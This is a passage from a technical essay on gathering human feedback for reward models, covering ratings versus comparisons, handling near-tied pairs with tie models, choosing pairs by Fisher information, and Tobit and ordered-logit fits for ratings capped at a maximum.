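A fair test of the two formats needs the same people to judge the same items in both. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran such a test on PPAINT, a dataset of 150 Chinese paintings in three categories of 50. Five different experts for each category rated its paintings from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

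Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares whole rankings:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

m is the number of experts and n is the number of paintings. S is the sum of the squared differences between each painting's total rank across the experts and the mean of those totals. W is 1 when the experts' rankings are identical and averages 0.2 when five experts' rankings are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, which correspond to average rank correlations between two experts of 0.74 and 0.62.

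The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about seven. Each expert rated a painting once but saw it in about 24 comparisons, and repeated judgements average out momentary noise. The advantage of comparisons is smaller when judged pair by pair. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same 612 pairs. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the real comparisons.

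Adding raters could have been a better use of time than collecting comparisons. A single expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, while three experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. Zhao and colleagues call the two results comparable, but the ratings took the three experts about 1.4 hours and the comparisons took the single expert about seven. The test favours the three experts, because they are most of the panel that produced the ranking they are tested against. Still, the result suggests that it is a mistake to collect hundreds of comparisons for items that ordinary ratings can already separate. Zhao and colleagues deliberately mixed good, medium and poor paintings, so the ratings had room to vary. Comparisons should have a larger advantage when every item is good.

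The experts used the rating scale very differently. The share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, and mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some of this variation may reflect differences between the categories, since each expert saw only one. But all of the experts had written descriptions of the five levels and could look at reference paintings while they worked, so clear wording and examples evidently don't make everyone use a scale the same way.

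Comparisons avoid this problem, but raters can favour an output because of its position. The PPAINT experts each chose the painting labelled A in 53% to 70% of their comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The ratings also favoured the second response, so it may have come from a stronger model more often. Randomising the order separately for each rater keeps position bias from favouring one output.

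PPAINT's average times give a rough idea of how long labeling outputs C and D would take. Rating a painting took about 34 seconds and comparing a pair took about 42, each covering all five qualities. At those speeds, the 274 ratings would take 2.6 hours. The comparisons would take 18 minutes, or 36 if noise affects each output separately.

### Putting comparisons on a rating scale

The comparisons in PPAINT put the paintings in order but don't show whether the best one deserves a 3 or a 5. Ratings are needed to fix the absolute scale. Zhao and colleagues combine the two with Elo, a system originally designed for ranking chess players:

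1. For each category and quality, choose up to two paintings at each of the ratings 2, 3 and 4, preferring those on which the experts agreed most. These are the anchors.
2. Start every painting at 1,500 points and go through the comparisons. The winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win transfers more. In the first pass, a win between two level paintings that aren't anchors transfers 16 points.
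3. After each pass, move every anchor 15% of the way back to a target based on its rating. The targets are 400 points apart for each step on the scale, so an anchor that has drifted 100 points above its target moves down by 15.
4. After 150 passes, convert each painting's points q into a score from 1 to 5 with

score = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

where a and b are the values that best fit the anchors' average ratings.

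The comparisons thus determine most of the order, while a few reliable ratings set the level. Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average with the same anchors, and by 0.282 without anchors. The choice of method therefore matters little once there are anchors. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, since both methods use the same comparisons and anchors.

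The method is harder to use for AI outputs, partly because it has no anchors at 5, so scores near the top depend on the shape of the logistic curve. Its comparisons also linked any two paintings in a category, either directly or through one other painting, whereas raters normally compare AI outputs only with others for the same prompt. Each prompt would therefore need its own anchors. With two responses per prompt, it's simpler to have raters score both and then compare them, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. The average of the ratings shows roughly how good the pair is, and the comparison shows which response is better.

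### When the two formats contradict each other

Combining ratings and comparisons assumes that they measure the same thing, but Bansal and colleagues found that they often disagree. The researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk to collect labels for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Thirteen people rated the responses one at a time and 13 others compared the pairs, with four people judging each item. The researchers paid $18 an hour and spent about $1,000 on 6,000 labels, or 17 cents each.

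They then combined three people's labels for each item and checked whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison. Ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59% of pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. In another 14.2%, the two formats gave opposite winners, which is about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

Ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority of three others in the same format and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. Scored the same way, their figures for ratings against comparisons work out to 63.1%. The two formats matched each other about as well as one person matched the majority within a single format. The format probably has some effect too, because the 63.1% figure combines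 three people's labels on each side, which should raise agreement.

Bansal and colleagues think that people pay attention to different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them, but their evidence is mixed. According to the abstract, people give higher ratings to dense responses but prefer accurate ones in comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, however, the people comparing responses preferred the denser one, while those giving ratings scored it lower.

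In HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. One likely reason is that the same raters gave both labels in one sitting and kept their answers consistent. This makes the data tidier, but the comparison provides less independent evidence. One format is a better check on the other if different people give the two labels, or if there is a break between them, as in PPAINT.

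Rating two outputs side by side is a compromise between the formats. Bansal and colleagues also collected such ratings, and 58% of 500 pairs came out differently than with separate ratings. Some of that difference is noise, because repeating the separate ratings would also change some results. Side-by-side ratings are still capped at the top of the scale, so a rater who wants to show that B is better than an excellent A has to lower A to a 4. That helps rank A and B, but the 4 no longer means the same as a 4 for an answer rated alone.

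The format people use to evaluate responses can also affect which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses to 553 prompts. They measured the win rate of the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over a random pick, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, too close to favour either model.

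### Asking about separate aspects

If every answer gets a 5 overall, raters may still see differences in depth, tone or formatting. Asking about each aspect can reveal these differences, but only some aspects are worth the extra time.

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on about 5,000 generated images that nine people had each rated from 1 to 4. They trained one reward model directly on the average ratings. Other models first predicted up to 12 aspects of an image, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny and whether its objects matched the prompt, then combined these into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, even with the same number of training images. Its advantage was larger with a fixed budget, because every aspect label costs money.

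AI models had supplied the aspect labels, so mistakes in those labels may explain the result. The weighted sum used to combine the aspects may also have been too simple. In a further test, the direct model's better predictions didn't lead to images that people liked more. When people compared images it had picked with images picked by a model using all 12 aspects, they preferred the direct model's image 25.6% of the time and the other model's 24.9%, and were unsure in the remaining 49.5%.

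People were even less certain about most individual aspects. They couldn't decide which image was more distorted in 31% of cases, which was more captivating in 63%, and which was funnier in 99%. Each question took between 13 seconds (funny) and 56 seconds (distorted). Answering all eight image-quality questions about one pair took 186 seconds, about as long as giving overall preferences for three and a half pairs at 53 seconds each.

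Aspects did help in a second experiment, for which Collins and colleagues made up a rule that classified images as good or bad by whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three aspects learned the rule better than one trained only on the good-or-bad labels. Adding the other, irrelevant aspects made little difference, but performance fell sharply when the model was trained on those alone. The aspect labels and the rule were artificial, so the experiment shows that the right aspects can help, but not which aspects matter for human preferences.

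Training on more aspects didn't help in HelpSteer2 either. A reward model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% of the model trained on helpfulness alone. Most coherence scores were at the maximum, so they could hardly have helped to separate good responses.

A cheap way to find useful aspects is to have raters explain their preferences, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, for a few hundred comparisons between good outputs. If many people who prefer B over A in the bread example mention its practical tips, "Does the answer give advice the user can act on?" is a promising question. A pilot can then measure how often raters are unsure, how long they take, and how often the output that wins on this aspect also wins overall. An aspect on which nearly every output gets the top rating does little to separate good outputs.

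## Deciding what to do with near-tied pairs

Comparisons, like scores, can fail to separate excellent answers. When two answers are very close in quality, raters may call them equal, barely prefer one, or disagree about which is better. These near-ties become more common as the policy improves. A team can discard them, train on them like any other pair, record them as ties, or change what raters compare so that fewer occur.

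### Llama 2's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the chat model, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered "unsure"). The team kept retraining the chat model and used the newer versions to write responses. Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to raters having to choose between two equally good responses.

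Easier prompts don't explain the rise. The team asked raters to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones, and the responses' reward-model scores fell from batch to batch, which suggests the prompts did get harder. New raters also joined throughout, so part of the rise could come from people who were quicker to say "unsure".

Meta's reward models matched the raters' choices much less often on close pairs:

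| Rater's preference | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The 54.7% doesn't show whether the reward model or the labels were at fault. If a rater agrees with the majority of raters with probability p, and the model picks the majority's choice with probability a, then

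accuracy = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If p is 55%, even a perfect model scores only 55%. If p is 65%, a score of 54.7% means the model picks the majority's choice in just 66% of pairs, so it has a lot left to learn. A second rater can help tell these cases apart, because two raters would agree on 50.5% of pairs in the first case and 54.5% in the second. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,200 pairs. Touvron and colleagues report that raters agreed less on similar responses, so rater disagreement accounts for at least some of the drop.

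### What a filter removes

For Llama 3, Meta discarded every pair rated below "better", both for training the reward model and for training the policy with DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A fixed rule like this gets more expensive as the policy improves. If it removes 30% of an early batch and 60% of a late one, a usable pair costs 1.4 times the price of a label at first and 2.5 times later.

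In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, because they expected such labels to add noise. The scale had no zero, and no remaining pair had votes more than two points apart, so votes could favour different responses only if they were −1 and 1. Two votes of −1 and one of 1, for example, average −0.33, which rounds to zero. The final dataset therefore contains only pairs whose kept votes all favour the same response.

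Requiring three matching votes makes the surviving labels more reliable but removes most of the close pairs. If 60% of raters prefer B, all three agree in 28% of cases, and they favour B in 77% of those. If 90% prefer B, all three agree in 73% of cases and almost always favour B.

Keeping only pairs whose three votes match also exaggerates the gaps between answers. If a single vote favours B with probability p, the odds that three matching votes favour B are p³ to (1 − p)³, so the log-odds are three times those of a single vote. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these labels perfectly would learn gaps three times too large. It would still rank the answers correctly, but training on its scores would need a drift penalty three times as strong to produce the same policy.

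### Keeping near-ties as wins

Llama 2 trained its reward models on pairs from all four preference levels. The loss set a larger target gap between scores when the stated preference was stronger, but it still counted a negligible preference as a win.

If raters have no preference and must pick one anyway, their labels shrink the estimated gaps. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate by how much, on the assumption that people who see a tie choose at random. In their model, a parameter θ controls how common ties are, and a true gap d becomes

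d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

With θ = 3, equally good answers tie half the time. A true gap of 0.2 is then estimated as 0.15, a gap of 1 as 0.77 and a gap of 3 as 2.54. The order of the answers never changes, and with this θ the error in the gap never exceeds 0.51.

In practice, near-ties can do more damage than that. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested their effect on DPO training for translation and summarisation. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, which were scored with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the winner. For summaries, Chen and colleagues used a trained model to find the closest pair for each prompt. They compared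 training on clear pairs alone with training on clear and tied pairs together.

Adding the tied pairs made the results worse on all three test sets, at nearly every distance from the starting model. The policies also stayed closer to that model. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that if people would split 50:50 on a pair, the ideal DPO policy keeps the starting model's odds between the two outputs. Tied pairs made up half of the translation data, so half of the training pairs worked to keep the policy near the starting model. No humans labelled these ties, and the clear pairs were the most extreme from 32 attempts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nearly all pairs are close.

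### Modelling ties explicitly

A tie can be an outcome of its own, with its own probability. Davidson proposed the best-known model of this kind in 1970. If d is B's score minus A's, the three probabilities are

```
P(B wins) = e^(d/2) / Z
P(A wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z
P(tie)    = 2ν / Z

with Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν
```

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. When ν is zero, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set ν to 1, which makes two equally good answers tie half the time. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different settings call for different values, so it's better to estimate ν from the data.

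In the bread example, B is one point ahead of A. With ν = 1, Z is 1.649 + 0.607 + 2 = 4.255. The chance that B wins is 1.649/4.255, or 39%, the chance that A wins is 14%, and the chance of a tie is 47%. Among raters who choose an answer, 73% choose B, the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, because allowing ties doesn't change the odds between the two answers.

| B's lead | B wins | Tie | A wins | Loss if the label is "tie" |
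|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 1.21 |

The reward model's training loss is the negative log of the probability it assigns to the rater's label. A win for B pushes the scores apart and a tie pulls them together, as the last column shows. A tie therefore gives information about the size of the gap but not its direction.

The main alternative is Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, which also underlies Liu, Ge and Zhu's formula. It assumes that raters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this is an ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, so it works like the rating model with three categories. If equally good answers again tie half the time, it predicts 42% ties at a gap of 1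 and 11% at a gap of 3, compared with 30% at a gap of 3 under Davidson's model. To find out which model suits a dataset, a collector can count how often raters call a tie when one answer is obviously better.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a simpler method that chatbot rankings have used, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. If Davidson's model with ν = 1 is right, this exactly halves every gap between scores. For example, B's 39% wins plus half of the 47% ties make 62%, which has log-odds of 0.5 instead of 1. The order of the scores and the ratio between any two gaps stay the same.

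More elaborate models of ties don't always fit better. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tried several ways of handling ties when ranking machine-learning algorithms across datasets. Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than ignoring ties or splitting them between the two sides. Those ties came from a statistical rule rather than from raters, so the result may not carry over to human ratings.

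In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replacing the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with either tie model removed the harm from adding tied pairs. Liu, Ge and Zhu also report that fine-tuning with a tie model beat the ordinary method, but their tie labels came from open-source language models because they had no human dataset with ties. It is still unclear how much tie models help with human labels.

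Whether raters should have a tie option depends on what they do without one. For two equally good answers in Davidson's model with ν = 1, a label collected with a tie option carries 0.125 units of Fisher information about the gap. Without that option, if raters who would have called a tie choose at random, the information falls to 0.0625. If they instead look again and find a preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model, it rises to 0.25. You can test this in a pilot by having the same people judge 200 close pairs twice, a few days apart and in a different order. Raters who choose at random would repeat their choice about half the time.

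### Why developers discard informative pairs

By the p(1 − p) formula, a comparison provides the most information about the gap between two answers when raters are evenly split. This is mostly compatible with discarding those pairs, because a reward model will never see the same two answers again and needs to learn what makes answers good in general.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, show how this changes the calculation. They treat the last layer of a reward model as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text. The Fisher information about the weights is then

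I = Σ (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ p(1 − p)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the lists of features of the two answers and the sum runs over all pairs. With a single feature, each term is just the squared feature difference times p(1 − p). If two answers have the same features, the pair carries no information about the weights, however evenly raters split.

Suppose a reward model has only two features, accuracy and clarity, and each has a true weight of 1. The last column of the table adds up the information about both weights.

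| How the answers differ | Accuracy difference | Clarity difference | Raters who prefer the first | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 0.1 | 0 | 52% | 0.002 |
| One more accurate, the other clearer | 2 | −2 | 50% | 2.00 |
| One more accurate | 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.42 |
| One better at both | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.14 |

The most and least informative pairs in the table are both near-ties. Comparing the almost identical answers reveals nothing useful, while comparing the answers that trade accuracy against clarity shows how much one is worth relative to the other. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) derives a similar product for neural reward models, using the difference between the two answers' reward gradients instead of the difference between their features.

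Both kinds of near-tie occur in real data. Liu, Ge and Zhu list pairs from Anthropic's public comparison data for which ten reward models predicted, on average, almost no difference. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind the user has in mind. In another, the user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and one response lists interpretations while the other is a paragraph about poverty and homelessness. Discarding the running pair loses almost no information, but the *Oliver Twist* pair could show whether people prefer lists or explanations.

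One good reason to discard near-ties is that the two outputs in many of them are too alike. Chen and colleagues' translation results fit this explanation. BLEURT scores determined the winners in training and also measured the final quality, so the labels were correct by the test's standard. Adding the tied pairs still hurt quality, and wrong labels can't explain that.

Human labels are less reliable on near-tied pairs, but a single wrong label also affects training less. If the model puts the better answer ahead by 3 points and the rater picks the other one, the Bradley-Terry loss is 3.05. If the lead is 0.2, the loss is only 0.80, and the correction to the gap is about 40% smaller. But such labels are common. Under Bradley-Terry, 45% of raters go against a lead of 0.2, compared with 5% for a lead of 3. In a large dataset, these conflicting labels average out and keep the estimated gap small.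 They do harm when the model memorises individual labels, which becomes more likely if it trains on the same data repeatedly. Touvron and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass because longer training led to overfitting.

The remaining explanation is that raters apply different criteria. When both models in one of Meta's evaluations answered a factual question correctly, raters sometimes preferred the Llama 2 response for its style. Suppose that for the trade-off pair in the table, half of the raters care mostly about accuracy and half mostly about clarity, so that 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the accurate answer. The overall split is still 50:50, but the label now carries only 18% as much information about the average rater's weights. That is still about as much as the label carries for a pair in which a single answer is more accurate. Dropping such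 pairs would also hide the disagreement from later users of the data.

This suggests that near-ties are mostly a problem when the dataset records them as ordinary wins. In the simulations with graded labels, where ties counted as 0.5, up to 75% of the pairs could be ties without much effect on accuracy. A collector who has already paid for near-ties could start by measuring how much the two responses' features differ in the last layer of the current reward model, then drop pairs whose features are almost identical. For the rest, it's better to keep every vote, so that the training labels preserve splits such as 2:1.

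### The effect on ranking good outputs

A strength filter removes more data from some parts of the quality range than from others. Suppose an early and a late batch each have 10,000 pairs, and the filter removes 30% of the early batch and 60% of the late one. The late batch, which has the best responses, shrinks from half of the training data to 36%. The filter probably removes the most data from prompts where both responses were excellent.

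The surviving pairs of good responses are also unusual, because raters tend to call one response significantly better when the other has a visible flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missed instruction. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to spot flaws, but it sees few examples of choosing between two responses that have none, which is what it has to do once the policy is good.

Touvron and colleagues would disagree about how much this matters, because they argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. That was reasonable in 2023, when the model still made many obvious mistakes. It becomes less convincing as clear pairs grow rare, which happened within 14 weeks in their own data.

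No experiment described here isolates how discarding near-ties affects the ranking of excellent responses, so the size of the harm is a guess. Meta's work on code does show a risk of strict filtering. When the Llama 3 team prepared examples for the policy to imitate, it at first kept only those that an earlier Llama model had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. The team fixed this by revising the answers to the hardest prompts until those answers passed the filter.

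Filtering the test set in the same way would hide the problem. If the four preference levels were equally common, keeping only the top two would raise the measured accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness model from 66% to 74% without any change to the model.

### Harder prompts and edited answers

Another option is to create pairs that are easier to judge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of training in which the team made the prompts more complex as the model improved and aimed them at areas where it was weak. Each pair of responses came from two models, which could differ in training data and methods, so the two responses were less likely to have nearly the same features.

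Harder prompts help only as long as they are hard for the policy. Near-ties became more common in Llama 2's data even though its prompts were also getting harder. A dataset of difficult prompts also provides little information about ordinary ones, such as the question about bread, where the policy already gives two good answers and users still have preferences.

For Llama 3, Meta also had raters improve the winning response, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Part of the data has three ranked responses: edited, then chosen, then rejected. This helps when both original answers are excellent, because the edited version can be better than either, so the reward model trains on an example of quality that the current policy doesn't reach.

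An edit also makes the difference between two answers clear. If a rater turns answer A into answer B by adding the advice about freezing and toasting, only the tips differ, so the label reflects little besides the value of practical tips. In the two-feature example, this pair resembles the one in which only accuracy differs. It is less informative than a pair with a good trade-off, but much more informative than two nearly identical answers.

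Ranking an edited output above the original assumes that the edit improved it, but nobody may have checked. Edited outputs may also share a trait other than quality, such as being longer, and a reward model could learn to prefer that trait. A blind comparison on a sample, like the one described earlier for top-rated outputs, can test whether the edits are improvements. If raters prefer the edited version only 60% of the time, the label "edited is better" is about as reliable as a label on a near-tie.

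### Choosing pairs before paying for labels

Avoiding uninformative pairs before rating takes less of raters' time than discarding them afterwards. Active learning uses the current reward model to help choose which pairs raters see next. Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts, with responses from three language models of two to eight billion parameters. One method picks the pairs closest to a predicted 50:50 split, and another picks those with the largest predicted gap. Their preferred method, D-optimal design, picks the batch that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix.

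The determinant is high only if the batch provides information about every combination of features. Among the four pairs in the earlier table, using the trade-off pair twice gives a determinant of zero, because it shows how much accuracy matters relative to clarity but not whether either matters in absolute terms. Combining the trade-off pair with the pair in which one answer is more accurate gives 0.42, the highest value for any two pairs. Combining it with the pair whose answers are almost identical gives 0.002.

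In each round, the algorithm chose from about 20,000 possible pairs and requested between 125 and 1,000 labels. Shen and colleagues then retrained the reward model and tested it on 500 responses to each held-out prompt, measuring how well it ranked them and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design did better than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise recommends choosing pairs by Fisher information instead of by rules of thumb.

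In Shen and colleagues' experiments, existing reward models stood in for people and supplied all the labels and test scores. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, but human raters are least consistent on close pairs, so using human labels could change how methods that seek out close pairs compare with methods that avoid them. The calculation also relies on the current model's estimate of p, which may be poor for excellent responses if earlier filtering removed most of the close pairs.

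Letting the algorithm pair responses to different prompts usually improved the results, and it helped the 50:50 method most. Based on the information formula, this may be because two responses with similar scores often have similar features if they answer the same prompt, but rarely do if they answer different prompts. This pairing would be harder to use with human raters, who would have to decide whether an answer about bread is better than one about tax. The simulated labels avoided that difficulty by comparing scores across prompts, though those scores may not be comparable.

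## Fitting ratings that stop at a maximum

A team may have thousands of single ratings, most of them at the top of the scale, and no budget for comparisons. It can still train its reward model on these ratings using a censored or ordered model instead of squared error. These models treat a top rating as a lower limit, which is closer to what a rater means than the exact value squared error assumes.

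### What squared error learns

Suppose the highest rating is 4 and raters perceive latent quality with normal noise of standard deviation 1. They report what they perceive, including fractions, but report 4 for anything higher. A model trained with squared error then learns the expected rating for each level of quality.

| Latent quality | Expected rating | Gain over the row above | Chance of a rating below 4 |
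|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | – | 84% |
| 4 | 3.60 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.92 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 6 | 3.99 | 0.07 | 2% |

As quality approaches the cap and passes it, equal improvements raise the expected rating by less and less, until they have almost no effect. An improvement changes a rating only if the rating is below the cap, so the last column also gives the slope of the expected rating at each quality level.

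The learned scores still rank individual outputs correctly, but the policy also depends on the size of the gaps between them. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, a true one-point lead should multiply an output's odds by 7.4. The learned gap between the outputs at 5 and 6 multiplies them by only 1.16, and a small error in the reward model could reverse it. Average learned scores can also rank policies incorrectly. A policy whose outputs are half at 3 and half at 6 has a mean quality of 4.5 but a mean learned score of 3.45, lower than the 3.60 of a policy that always produces a 4.

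Squared error also penalises outputs that divide opinion, because the cap removes the very high ratings that would have balanced the low ones. An output with a latent quality of 5 and rating noise with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected rating of 3.60, the same as an uncontroversial output with a latent quality of 4.

Wang and Li simulated this problem with pairs of test scores. The two tests had the same true mean, but true scores on the second were 1.5 times as spread out, and 10% of people reached the maximum on the first. With 500 people, an ordinary t-test reported a difference in 63% of simulated studies, when it should have been 5%. With 30% at the maximum, it reported one in 99%. More data makes this worse, because the estimate gets more precise without getting closer to the truth. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, and *High-dimensional Censored Regression via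 the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) notes that least squares has this flaw whenever the outcome is censored.

### The Tobit model

The usual repair for censored scores is the Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin. It keeps squared error for ratings below the cap and uses a different loss for ratings at the cap:

```
z < b:   L = (r − z)² / (2s²) + log s
z = b:   L = −log Φ((r − b) / s)
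```

Here r is the reward model's score, z the rating, b the highest possible rating and s the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, so the second line is the negative log of the chance that a rater perceives a value of at least b. The table compares the two losses for a rating of 4 when s is 1.

| Score r | Half the squared error | Tobit loss |
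|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

Squared error pulls a score of 6 back towards 4. The Tobit loss leaves it almost alone, and pushes a score of 4 upwards.

For example, suppose ten raters give one output eight 4s and two 3s, and another output six 4s and four 3s. The average ratings are 3.80 and 3.60. The scores that minimise the Tobit loss with s = 1 are 4.68 and 4.10, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.58. The two 3s stop the first score from rising further.

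In Wang and Li's simulations, the Tobit model brought the rate of false differences back to between 4% and 6%. With a real difference of half a standard deviation and equal spreads, ignoring the cap understated the difference by about 15% when a tenth of the first scores were at the maximum, and by 39% when three tenths were. The Tobit estimates were almost unbiased, but the true scores in these simulations were normally distributed, as the model assumes. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018) warns that the Tobit model depends on strong assumptions about the distribution, which is a problem when nobody can check them, and nobody can check them above the cap.

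In real data, the correction can change the estimates a lot or hardly at all. Wang and Li reanalysed a memory test in which 96 young adults tried to recall 12 words. A third of them recalled all 12 on one occasion and 42% did on the next. The estimated improvement was 0.18 words without the correction and 0.38 with it. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks, applied the same correction to its attitude scales. In one study the Tobit estimates were larger than the least-squares ones, but in another there was no sign that a ceiling had hidden an effect. Fitting both models takes little effort, and a large difference between them shows that the results depend on how the model treats the cap.

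The Tobit loss needs individual ratings rather than averages. If three raters give a 4, a 4 and a 2, the average of 3.33 looks uncensored, although two of the three ratings are censored. The loss also treats a 3 as exactly 3. Raters who can only give whole numbers presumably round, so a 3 might stand for anything from 2.5 to 3.5, and a 4 for anything above 3.5.

### Ordered logit for single ratings

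The ordered logit model avoids this problem by treating every rating as a range. Its loss for a rating of k is

L = −log[σ(t(k) − r) − σ(t(k−1) − r)]

where t(k−1) and t(k) are the thresholds on either side of the category. For the top rating this becomes −log σ(r − t), where t is the last threshold, so it is the binary cross-entropy of a top-or-not label. The reward model learns the thresholds together with the scores, and the steps between ratings no longer have to be equal.

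In the bread example, the threshold for a 5 is 1.5 and answer A's score is 2.5. The model gives a 73% chance to a 5 and a 19% chance to a 4, so the losses for those ratings are 0.31 and 1.65. If the score rises to 3.5, the losses become 0.13 and 2.41. A single 4 therefore lowers the score much more than a single 5 raises it.

The ten ratings from the Tobit example, moved up by one to fit this 1-to-5 scale, give scores of 2.95 and 2.09. The gap of 0.86 is about half a standard deviation of logistic noise, similar to the Tobit result. But its standard error is about 1.0, so ten ratings of each output aren't enough to establish which is better. Both models correct the scale without adding information to the labels.

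When training the model, a developer has to fix one threshold, for instance at zero, to anchor the scale. The thresholds stay in order if the model learns the distances between them as positive numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which fits a similar model to graded comparisons, also penalises large thresholds so that training converges. If each prompt has only a few ratings, it makes sense to share thresholds across prompts and learn them from all the data. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes this option for the same model with normal noise.

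### When every rating is the maximum

Both models fail when a kind of output always gets the top rating, because the ratings put no upper bound on its reward. Suppose the reward model has seen ten ratings of such outputs, all of them 4s. Under the Tobit model with s = 1, the chance of getting these ratings at a score of r is Φ(r − 4)¹⁰. This is 0.1% at a score of 4 and 5% at a score of 4.65, so the data are good evidence against low scores. But the chance keeps rising with the score, so the best-fitting score is infinite.

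Something other than the ratings must then determine the value, such as when training stops, or regularisation, a penalty that keeps scores or weights small. The next table shows the score that minimises the Tobit loss plus a penalty of (r − 3)²/(2w²), where a larger w means a weaker penalty.

| Ratings, all of them 4 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.20 | 5.87 |
| 100 | 6.25 | 6.74 |

The developer's choice of w changes the score by half a point or more. The number of ratings changes it by about a point, which is worse because common kinds of output get higher rewards than rare ones even when both have perfect ratings. A policy trained on these scores would favour the kinds of output most common in the dataset.

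A Tobit model can better estimate the quality of top-rated outputs by using features they share with lower-rated ones. Suppose answers with no practical tips have a latent quality of 3, answers with one tip 4, and answers with two tips 5. Many of these answers' ratings are below the cap, so the model can learn that a tip is worth about one point. It then scores an answer with three tips at 6, even if every such answer in the data got the maximum rating of 4.

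This extrapolation is reasonable if the feature varies among outputs rated below the cap and there is reason to think further increases are worth just as much. Removing factual errors probably keeps helping until none are left. Adding tips probably helps only until the answer gets too long, and the ratings won't show the decline if raters still give the answer a 4. Extrapolation is also unsafe for a quality that appears only in top-rated outputs, such as elegance in a proof, because there are no lower ratings from which to estimate its value.

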